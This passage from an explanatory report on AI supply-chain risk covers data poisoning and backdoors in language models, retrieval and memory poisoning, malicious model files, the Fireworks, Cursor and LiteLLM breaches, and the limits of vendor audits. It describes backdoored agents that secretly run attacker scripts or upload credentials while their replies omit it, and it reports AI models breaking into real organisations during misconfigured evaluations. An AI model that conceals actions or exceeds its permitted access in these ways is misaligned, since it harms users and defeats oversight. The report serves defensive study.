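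The same pattern holds in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack succeeded with a given number of poisoned ones. But the number needed depends heavily on the task. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 15 poisoned examples reliably planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23. In *PoisonForge* (2026), 10 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 were enough to bias answers on a chosen kind of task, with an average success rate of 38.8 per cent across 12 models. In another experiment, a backdoor that steals credentials through a tool call needed at least 750 poisoned examples.

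### What larger models and later training change

Customers almost never use a model straight from pretraining. The developer first fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, then often on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Evidence is mixed on whether this training removes a backdoor.

In a 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of a model's pretraining data with one of four aims at a time: to make the model produce gibberish, express false beliefs, leak prompts or comply with harmful requests. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the first three effects survived later training to a measurable degree, but compliance with harmful requests didn't survive as well.

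Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that write terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can edit the script at any time, and so change the harm without changing the backdoor. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation. The other was a file path containing "anthropic", which could appear in the normal work of someone at that company, so the attacker would not need to plant the trigger once the agent was in use.

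After clean fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, the file path made the 4-billion-parameter agent write the malicious command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. With the rare string, the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent. On test prompts without either trigger, the agents never wrote the command. These rates are higher than they would be for a single try, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted one malicious command as a success. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, which on the paper's ratios is about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, success fell to 1.4 per cent in a single training run.

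Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite effect of size. Their poisoned data made models prefer one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, even without a trigger in the prompt. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the tokens shifted the preference by about 19 percentage points before fine-tuning, in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

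The form of the poison may explain some of this disagreement. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. When they used sample conversations instead, success with the file path on the largest model dropped from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent. They suggest that later training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than something learned as a fact. Graf and colleagues' texts were all questions with answers, which are closer to sample conversations. But this explanation is only a guess, because their models were also smaller and a general preference differs from a reaction to a trigger.

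Backdoors planted during fine-tuning can disappear too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a round of clean DPO disabled one at all three model sizes tested. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes short triggers that nearly stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, and longer ones that kept working after several. So a customer can't infer that a backdoor is gone just because the developer did safety training. The customer can't rely on model size either, because *PoisonForge* found no consistent relation between size and vulnerability from 2 to 32 billion parameters.

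### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A data supplier can use one model to write training examples for another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such examples can transmit a trait without any visible sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, in which a "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model learns from those numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes favours cats too, although the training data contains no reference to them.

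The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning that both started from the same pretrained weights. Cloud and colleagues did not find it between models with different bases. This is probably because the trait shifts the teacher's weights slightly, which leaves faint patterns in whatever the teacher writes. Training on that output pushes a student's weights in a similar direction if it started from the same weights, but changes them in other ways if it didn't.

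This condition narrows the threat, but many companies fine-tune the same few open models, so it won't be rare for a supplier and a customer to share one. The supplier could pass on a trait without knowing its own model has it. A reviewer who reads every example would find only numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about inspecting data for meaning. The paper also found that related traits tend to rise together early in the student's training and separate later.

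It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The argument covers only models whose weights are public. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. If LoRA is the cause, a customer's exposure depends on the training method as well as the data.

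### Poisoned documents and memories

Poisoning a retrieval store is much simpler because it requires no training. The assistant fetches the stored documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's, so a planted document must resemble the question closely enough to rank near the top, and it must contain the answer the attacker wants. An attacker can often get a document to rank that high by repeating the likely question in its text.

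In PoisonedRAG, the best-known study of this attack, researchers planted five documents for each target question and got the answer they wanted more than 90 per cent of the time, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. A large document store gives little protection either. If an assistant retrieves five documents per question, five well-made forgeries can fill the list, however many genuine documents rank below them.

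The planted text may contain hidden instructions, as in indirect prompt injection, but false information can be enough. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant for the printing company's bank details, and a forged notice in the file index gives a new account number. The assistant would be doing its job correctly by repeating the number, and a filter that looks for commands in retrieved text would find none.

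An agent's memory works much like a retrieval store, except that the agent writes some of the entries itself. An attacker who can't access the store directly can therefore try to get the agent to save something false, as in Chu's example of a planted web page that affects an unrelated session weeks later. Deleting a poisoned document stops the assistant from retrieving it, which is an advantage over poisoned weights. But the company must first find it, along with any memories or files the agent has since based on it.

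### A model from a dishonest publisher

So far the attacker has controlled only some of the data, but a publisher that trains a model and offers it for download controls the whole training process. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, built such a model to see what a customer would notice. They wrote about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does programming work through tool calls. Each had a clean copy, with a system date before 2026, and a poisoned copy, with a date in 2026 and an additional tool call that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. The two copies were otherwise identical, including the assistant's reply to the user, which never mentioned the upload.

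The researchers fine-tuned two open models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, on both sets. The poisoned models made the malicious call on at least 99.6 per cent of requests when the date was in 2026, and on at most 0.6 per cent when it was earlier. Their replies never mentioned the upload. The original model, given the same call and its result, mentioned it more than 90 per cent of the time, so the poisoned models had learned to omit it from the training examples. A customer who tested a poisoned model in 2025 would have found nothing wrong, and might have been pleased with it, because the poisoned models chose the right tool call on 88 to 90 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with 57 to 60 per cent for the originals.

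The attack depends on how many poisoned and clean examples the publisher includes. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model often also made the malicious call on ordinary requests, which would expose the attack. A publisher who controls the whole training set can easily avoid both problems.

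### Malicious code in the model file

A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malware, which is a separate danger from a backdoor. A backdoor is a pattern in the numbers that make up the model's weights. It does nothing until the model receives the trigger, and then it acts only through the model's output and whatever tools the agent can call. Malware is a program in the model file that can run as soon as somebody loads the file, with all the permissions of the software that loads it.

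Some model file formats can carry code. Pickle, a long-standing Python format, saves a model's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding it, and the computer follows those instructions when it opens the file. An attacker can add other instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns of malicious code in the installation scripts that accompany a model. It cites 2025 research that found malicious model files still appearing on popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them.

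Formats that store only numbers prevent this attack, and the Centre recommends them because they rarely have significant drawbacks. But if the company converts a poisoned model to one of these formats, it removes the unwanted program and keeps the backdoor. A digital signature doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned one. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not look, though another program then has to extract and run them.

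The two dangers can also affect different parties. If the company behind the office assistant rents its model from an inference host, the host loads the file, so malicious code in it would run on the host's machines, where it might have access to other customers' requests. A backdoor in the weights would leave the host unharmed and act through the company's own agent, which has access to the staff's mail and files.

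## What happens to customers when an AI vendor is breached?

An intruder at an inference host can harm the host's customers without a poisoned model or a hidden instruction, because the host already holds some of their data and often some of their keys. This happened to three customers of Fireworks AI in October and November 2026. Uber lost its drivers' licence details, Notion lost customers' chats, and Cursor ended up distributing malware.

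### Two break-ins at Fireworks

Fireworks runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. On 6 October, it discovered unauthorized use of its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) uses the companies' notices to reconstruct what happened next. Fireworks at first reported that the intruder had reached environment variables, the settings a program reads while it runs, in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored keys and tokens for other services in these variables. Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or requests.

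The attacker got in a second time on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had suffered a security incident the day before, which the attacker used to reach those machines and run a program on them. Fireworks detected this the same day, but the attacker had already reached more customer data. UNN, citing Bloomberg, puts the number of files in the tens of thousands.

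On 9 November Fireworks published a longer list of losses, which now included account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. Fireworks explains in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* that it had known only about the stored secrets when it wrote the first bulletin. It published that bulletin three days after the discovery, too early for "no evidence of access" to mean much. A customer who relied on the bulletin might have replaced its keys and assumed that its datasets were safe. By mid-November Fireworks had still not said how the intruder got the internal credentials.

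### Uber's driver records

Uber had built a cloud storage environment specifically for Fireworks' work. It held images of driver's licences and the text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. On 7 October, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, the attacker used Fireworks' credentials to access the environment.

According to the notice that Uber's lawyer filed in Iowa, quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, Uber's own cloud security team oversaw this environment and had switched on alerts. None went off, because the attacker had valid credentials and used data flows that the compromise at Fireworks had opened. Uber's monitoring therefore could not distinguish the attacker from Fireworks. The damage was limited to that environment because the credentials gave no access to anything else at Uber.

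Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. According to Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, Uber established on 13 October that the attacker had reached drivers' personal information. But its notice to California's attorney general is dated 10 November, 32 days after the warning from Fireworks and 34 days after the theft. Early reports counted only a few thousand drivers because few states had published figures. The latest total, 149,346 people, comes from an Oregon filing cited in UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. Uber told California drivers by letter that it had found no misuse of the data so far.

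Most of these drivers had probably never heard of Fireworks, and Uber did not name the vendor in its notice. Whittaker identified it in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*, and Uber then confirmed the name.

### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion used Fireworks to run open models in its product and to classify queries for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. The stolen transcripts came from Insights. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* traces the theft to the attackers' entry through the cloud provider, which would date it to 24 October.

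Fireworks told Notion on the evening of 2 November, nine days later. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* gives the rest of the timeline. At first the companies thought the attacker had taken only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected Fireworks the next morning anyway and deleted its files there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved. Notion had a confirmed list two days later and began telling customers on 9 November. The breach affected under 1 per cent of workspaces.

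The records contained no authors' names or workspace identifiers, and Notion could not link most of them to an account. But they did contain whatever people had typed, including any passwords or keys pasted into a chat, so the absence of names offered limited protection. Deleting the files on 3 November did not affect the copies the attacker already had. If Notion is right that Fireworks had promised to keep nothing, some of the deleted files should not have existed.

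### From a read-only key to Cursor's marketplace

The attack on Cursor took several more steps. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* describe these steps, based on Cursor's report of 13 November.

1. Cursor gave Fireworks a key to a storage bucket, an online folder that the two companies used for sharing data. The key allowed reading only.
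2. The attacker got the key from Fireworks and copied the bucket's contents. These were records of programmers' sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025, from people who had not turned on its Privacy Mode.
3. Some of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The records came from under 0.05 per cent of users, and the credentials affected under 0.01 per cent of customers.
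4. The attacker used these credentials to enter online services that Cursor's staff worked with. There the attacker took archived source code, some support emails, usage figures and more credentials, including some that customers had sent to the support team.
5. Cursor noticed the activity, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. By then the attacker had one that could publish extensions.
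6. On 29 October the attacker used it to put altered copies of Claude Code in the cache from which Cursor's marketplace serves downloads.

The attacker had read-only access to the bucket and could not change anything in it, but the files there contained credentials with wider permissions elsewhere.

The altered extension ran its extra code as soon as the editor loaded it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the code added the attacker's login key to the machine and opened a connection to the attacker's server, retrying about once a minute. It also sent back the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials, which would help the attacker choose which machines to steal from first.

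The remote login often failed. On Macs, a faulty check usually skipped the step that would have enabled it, and on most Mac and Windows machines that step needed administrator rights the extension lacked. At most 5,000 people received the extension, and the attacker could probably enter the machines of far fewer.

Phorion, the security firm that analysed the malware, said it had found the package on Open VSX, a public marketplace that serves several code editors. Cursor later said that Open VSX was not compromised and that the attacker had altered only Cursor's cache. Cursor is in a better position than Phorion to know what happened on Cursor's servers, but it also has an interest in the answer.

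Cursor warned the public quickly. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reported the details on 30 October, a day after the attack. The public learned two weeks later that the attack had begun with a key held by Fireworks.

### Were the three losses one attack?

No public statement confirms that a single intrusion was behind all three. The theft from Uber came a day after Fireworks discovered that its internal credentials had been misused, and the theft from Notion seems to belong to the second entry. Cursor's key might have been among the secrets exposed in the first, but this is a guess. Fireworks attributes the activity to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models. An extension that lists the credentials on each machine would be useful to such a group, but also to many other attackers.

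Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), published on 7 November, reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI coding company, Cognition, had already said on a podcast that keys stolen from Fireworks had helped the attackers get into Cursor. He called this preliminary, and neither Cursor nor Fireworks had confirmed it. He turned out to be right, but customers deciding in early November which keys to cancel had little information beyond his remark.

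### Stolen keys and the bills they run up

LLMjacking means selling access to models through stolen keys. The reseller's customers send their requests through the key owner's account, and the owner gets the bill. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a service that offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. One of its suppliers of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly a million dollars.

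Wiz, a cloud security company, tracked two companies' keys after a breach at one of the AI platforms attacked that autumn. In both cases, Infobae reports, someone tested the key with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. One key then received a few dozen calls a day until the fourth day, when about 800,000 calls arrived in 30 hours. Although the other key had restrictions on its use, a reseller's group made more than a million successful calls with it a week after the theft. Together, the two cases cost over $100,000 at list prices.

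Those gaps of several days make a prompt warning valuable. Fireworks notified customers affected by its first incident one to three days after discovering it, which would have been soon enough in both of Wiz's cases. Even a prompt warning can come too late, though. OpenCode, whose console stores programmers' keys to several model providers, warned its users the day after an attack on 16 October. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) quotes Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security firm BreachLock, as saying that some users' charges had reached four figures before the disclosure.

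A customer also has to revoke the key with the company that issued it. Deleting it from the breached vendor's platform removes one copy but doesn't stop the key from working.

### Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai

Uber, Notion and Cursor had each chosen Fireworks, so they could at least have listed it as a vendor. In April 2026 Vercel disclosed a breach that began at Context.ai, a maker of AI software for office work with which Vercel had no contract.

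At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. This gave Context.ai an OAuth token, which lets one service act in a user's account at another without the user's password. Attackers broke into Context.ai's cloud systems in March and apparently took some of its users' tokens. They used one to get into the employee's Google account and, through it, reached the credentials of a limited number of Vercel's customers.

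Vercel encrypts the environment variables its customers store, but it allows some to be marked as not sensitive, and the attackers could read those. Help Net Security quotes Context.ai as saying that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Both companies therefore had some part in the breach. Vercel (2026) declared the incident closed on 16 October, six months later.

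A review of Vercel's contracts would not have revealed Context.ai, because one person gave it access by accepting a permission request, without involving the purchasing department.

### What the vendor holds and what its access reaches

A customer's exposure to a vendor breach depends on what the vendor holds and what it can access. In Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*, a director of the security group Unit 42 says of stolen credentials that "the extent of the damage ultimately depends on the permissions attached".

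The two parts can be combined. Let *H* be everything a vendor holds for a customer, including keys. For any collection of things *X*, let *R*(*X*) be whatever the credentials in *X* can open. An attacker who has *H* can open *R*(*H*), look for credentials there, and use those in turn:

*E*₀ = *H*,  *E*ₖ₊₁ = *E*ₖ ∪ *R*(*E*ₖ).

The customer's exposure, *E*, is everything the attacker has once another round adds nothing new. This is an upper limit on what the attacker would actually get, because a credential may have expired or someone may notice the attack before it is complete.

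Mixpanel held no keys for OpenAI, so *R*(*H*) was empty and *E* was just *H*. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of effects outside Mixpanel's systems. The danger from Braintrust, the testing firm, came mainly from *R*, because it held customers' keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust discovered its breach in May 2026 and a day later told customers to replace the keys.

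The process ended after one round for Uber but took three for Cursor: the key gave access to the bucket, credentials in the bucket gave access to internal services, and a credential from those services gave access to the marketplace. A security questionnaire limited to what data a vendor stores would have covered only the start of this chain. Credentials affecting under 0.01 per cent of Cursor's customers were enough to expose thousands of people to malware, so the share of customers affected is also a poor guide to the harm.

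But a breach can be serious even when the vendor's reach is short. Uber had confined Fireworks to one environment, as a cautious customer should, but still lost the details of 149,346 people because that environment held them all. Zero trust mainly reduces *R*, so a customer also has to reduce *H* by sending the vendor less data.

### The chance that one of forty vendors fails

Suppose a company has 40 independent vendors, each with a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance of at least one compromise is then

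1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55,

or about 55 per cent. Over two years it is about 80 per cent.

The 2 per cent is an assumption, and real vendors vary widely. But the calculation shows how a company can approve each vendor for good reasons and still be more likely than not to have a breach at one of them. Dropping half the vendors would lower the yearly figure to about 33 per cent, and so would halving the risk at every vendor. For most companies, dropping vendors is probably easier, since they can end a contract but can't do much about how well a vendor runs its servers.

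The figure counts compromises regardless of harm, so a breach at a vendor that holds only office addresses counts the same as one at a vendor with a key to the marketplace. To learn which vendors pose the most risk, a company would have to weight each vendor's chance of failure by its exposure *E*.

### When vendors share a supplier

Now suppose ten of the 40 vendors rent machines from the same cloud provider, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a breach there compromises all ten. To keep the comparison fair, let each of the ten have a slightly lower chance of failing for other reasons, about 1.01 per cent, so that every vendor's total risk is still 2 per cent. The chance of a year without any compromise becomes

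0.98³⁰ × 0.99 × 0.9899¹⁰ ≈ 0.49.

| | All 40 independent | Ten share a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk for each vendor | 2% | 2% |
| Average number compromised in a year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of at least one | 55% | 51% |
| Chance of ten or more in the same year | About 1 in 200 million | About 1 in 100 |

The last row matters more than the first three to a company that has to replace keys, warn customers and find substitutes for ten vendors in the same week. Reviewing the vendors one at a time would not reveal this problem, because each has the same risk in both columns. The first three rows alone could also make the shared provider look harmless, or even slightly helpful.

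Fireworks was a shared supplier of this kind. A company that used Notion for documents and Cursor for programming would have counted two vendors in unrelated businesses, but both depended on Fireworks, which depended on its cloud provider. Shared software can link vendors in the same way, as happened in the compromises of the gateway library LiteLLM.

A mistake in one testing firm's environment could affect several AI laboratories that otherwise have little in common. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents at three competing laboratories in 2026 involved the same firm, Irregular. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models at three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. Responsibility is in dispute, and "misconfigured" could mean that the testing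 firm set up the environment badly or that the laboratory gave its model more access than the test required.

Several vendors can also be breached around the same time without sharing a supplier. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers, including Fireworks, that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. It found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group. In several cases, the attackers were after keys to language models, which had a ready market. When the price of stolen access rises, every vendor that stores such keys becomes a more attractive target at the same time. A company that estimated its vendors' risk from a year with few incidents would therefore have underestimated the risk that autumn, even if it had traced every supplier correctly.

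## What do a vendor's audits, certificates and signatures prove?

A company that wants to know how likely a vendor is to fail can rarely inspect the vendor's machines, so it asks for assurance, meaning evidence that the vendor is secure. For the office assistant, this might include audit reports, certificates, completed questionnaires and digital signatures on the software. Each of these usually supports a much narrower claim than "this vendor is secure".

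### What each document claims

| Form | Who makes the claim | The claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor | Its answers to the customer's questions are true | The day of the answers, and the systems in the questions |
| SOC 2 Type I | An accounting firm that the vendor pays | The vendor's controls are suitably designed | One date, and the systems in the vendor's description |
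| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm that the vendor pays | The controls are suitably designed and worked | A past period, usually 3 to 12 months, and the systems in the description |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body that the vendor pays | The vendor manages information security as the standard requires | Three years with yearly checks, and the scope on the certificate |
| ISO 42001 | A certification body that the vendor pays | The vendor manages its AI systems as the standard requires | Three years with yearly checks, and the scope on the certificate |
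| Bill of materials | The vendor | The product contains these components in these versions | One release |
| Build provenance | The service that built the file | This file came from this source through this process | One file |
| Digital signature | Whoever can use the signing key | The key's user signed exactly these bytes | One file |

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, the rules and mechanisms it uses to protect its systems. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and, according to the technology news site TechInformed, cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The criteria set broad goals, such as limiting access to authorised people, and the vendor writes the specific controls intended to meet them. A Type I report assesses those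 controls on a single date, so a vendor that introduced a control on 29 June can get a clean report for 30 June. A vendor can also have a report in which the auditor lists failures or qualifies the opinion, and a customer who sees only a badge on the vendor's website won't know.

The ISO standards cover how a company manages risk. ISO 27001 requires a company to identify its information security risks, decide what to do about each and review the results. The standard lists 93 controls, and a company can omit any of them if it justifies doing so. ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies a similar method to the risks of developing or using AI.

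A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. These lists are most useful after someone has discovered a bad component, because a customer can search them for it. They don't help much before that, because a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents would have the same name and version in the list as one believed to be clean.

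### Samples, exclusions and old reports

An auditor testing a control usually checks a sample of the occasions on which the vendor should have applied it. If a fraction *f* of those occasions went wrong and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding no failure is about

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose a vendor had to revoke 500 keys but failed to revoke ten, and an auditor checks 25 of them at random. The auditor has about a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten failures. If the vendor had failed to revoke only one key, the chance of missing it would be 95 per cent. Sampling is better at finding common failures than rare ones, but a single unrevoked key may be enough for an attacker.

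A SOC 2 report can also leave out the vendor's own suppliers, which is called a carve-out. The report then names those suppliers and lists the controls that the vendor assumes they have. The auditor still checks how the vendor supervises its suppliers. According to TechInformed, the auditor can use one criterion, CC9.2, to report that this supervision isn't working. But checking that a vendor reviews its cloud provider each year doesn't test the cloud provider itself, so the security claim includes an assumption about each excluded supplier that the auditor hasn't tested.

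Reports also go out of date. If a report covers 2025 and a customer reads it in October 2026, the newest evidence in it is more than nine months old. Vendors often cover the gap with a bridge letter stating that nothing important has changed, so the customer is again relying on the vendor's word. An article for lawyers on the legal news site Mondaq suggests asking what the vendor has changed since the report, which systems the report covers, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest.

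### Would an auditor test for prompt injection?

Neither the SOC 2 criteria nor ISO 27001 requires a test for prompt injection or a poisoned model. Both have general requirements that could cover such tests, such as looking for vulnerabilities and guarding against malicious software. A vendor can get a clean report without a control for these tests, but if it wrote one that required testing each new model with poisoned tool descriptions, the auditor would check that it did so.

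ISO 42001 comes closer to covering prompt-level and data-level threats. It requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems, and it has controls for testing those systems and recording where their data came from. Its guidance lists data poisoning as a threat to consider. But the company decides which tests to run and what result is good enough, so one certified company might try ten hostile prompts and another ten thousand. A customer who cares about prompt injection needs to see the tests and their results, because the certificate alone doesn't show whether the company tested for it.

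### March 2026: an attack through the security scanner

A vendor that holds certificates can still be attacked. According to TechInformed, attackers compromised the gateway library LiteLLM in March 2026, while its enterprise page advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification.

The attack began at another company, Aqua Security, whose free program Trivy scans software for known weaknesses. Aqua explains in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that it replaced its credentials after an earlier incident but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. An attacker with a still-valid token could have used it to read the new credentials over the next few days. On 19 March attackers published malicious versions of Trivy.

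LiteLLM used the scanner Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated process that tests, builds and publishes new versions. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* traces the problem to a script that always installed the newest version of Trivy. LiteLLM later named two other weaknesses: it kept permanent publishing credentials in environment variables, and different jobs shared one environment. Trivy didn't need those credentials, but a malicious version of it could apparently access them.

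On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that collected cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords and sent them to an outside server. In the second version, this code ran whenever Python started. A bug in the code crashed the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, who raised the alarm.

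Accounts of the damage differ. LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, because it runs the index and published after the others. Many downloads come from automated builds, however, so the number of downloads is not the number of people affected. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

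A genuine audit might have prevented the attack on LiteLLM, since an auditor who examined the pipeline closely could have objected to the permanent credentials or the shared environment. But the SOC 2 criteria don't specifically require a company to pin its scanner to a fixed version, and an auditor would probably have counted the scanner in LiteLLM's favour. LiteLLM could therefore have deserved a clean report for the months before the attack and still been compromised.

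### The accusations against Delve

It is also unclear how much LiteLLM's certificates proved. Two days after the attack, TechCrunch reported that Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing audits, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. Some of Delve's customers were already accusing it of producing fake audits.

DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous author who worked for one of those customers, made the main accusations in *Delve*. DeepDelver alleges that Delve supplied invented records of board meetings and tests, and wrote auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence. More than 99 per cent of its customers in the previous six months had supposedly gone through two audit firms, which simply signed what they received. DeepDelver also says that Delve filled in a customer's public security page before the customer had done any work, and that the page listed a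 penetration test that never took place. The accusations rely partly on audit reports that leaked from Delve through a public spreadsheet. According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), DeepDelver found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical apart from the customer's name, logo and signature.

Delve denies the accusations. It says that it doesn't carry out audits, that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It has acknowledged giving customers templates for documenting their processes. Four days after its first reply, it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests.

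Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud by itself, since audit reports contain a lot of standard text and Delve's customers used the same templates. Conclusions written before an audit would be much more serious, because an auditor is supposed to design the tests and judge the evidence independently. No public ruling by a court, regulator or professional body seems to settle the matter. LiteLLM announced on 30 March that it would seek new certification with Vanta, another compliance company, and find independent auditors.

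Nothing public suggests that Delve had any part in the attack, and the accusations don't establish that LiteLLM's report was false. If it was, customers learned nothing from it about LiteLLM's controls, whether or not anyone attacked the company. The malicious scanner could still have got through even if the report was genuine. So the attack isn't evidence against Delve, and clearing Delve of the accusations wouldn't show that its customers are safe.

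### Who escaped in March

Most customers who avoided the malicious versions had software that didn't update automatically. A program that depends on LiteLLM can accept any version above some minimum, in which case it normally gets the newest one, or it can pin the dependency to one exact version. A lock file also records a hash for each package, a short value computed from the package's contents that changes if the contents change.

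| How the customer installed LiteLLM during the attack | Result |
|---|---|
| With no version, or with a minimum version only | Could receive a malicious version |
| With an exact earlier version, or from an existing lock file | Received the earlier version |
| From LiteLLM's official Docker image | Received a safe version, because the image pinned its dependencies |
| Through another package that accepted new versions | Could receive a malicious version without having chosen LiteLLM |

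Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that one company checked its own projects and found that those with lock files were completely protected, while those that installed LiteLLM without one were vulnerable. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version.

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, the last row of the table, and 2,054 of them (88 per cent) allowed the malicious versions to be installed. A company that had pinned every package it chose could still have received a malicious version through one of them, unless its lock file also covered their dependencies.

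PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. That would have been more than enough in March, when PyPI removed the malicious versions within three hours. But a cooldown works only if somebody else finds the problem during the delay, and in March a bug in the malware helped people find it.

Both methods delay repairs as well as attacks. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. It later disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checked keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Customers who had followed the advice and stayed on 1.82.6 were safe from the malware but had the flaw. PyPI recommends combining a cooldown with a scan for known vulnerabilities, so that urgent repairs aren't delayed.

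### October 2026: stolen identities and the official release process

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes separate repositories for testing and publishing, short-lived credentials, and signed Docker images. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish a release. Soon after the attack, LiteLLM had said that it wanted users to be able to "independently verify that a release came from us".

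On 21 October the new process published malware. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give LiteLLM's own account:

1. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental platform for running coding agents. The team noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
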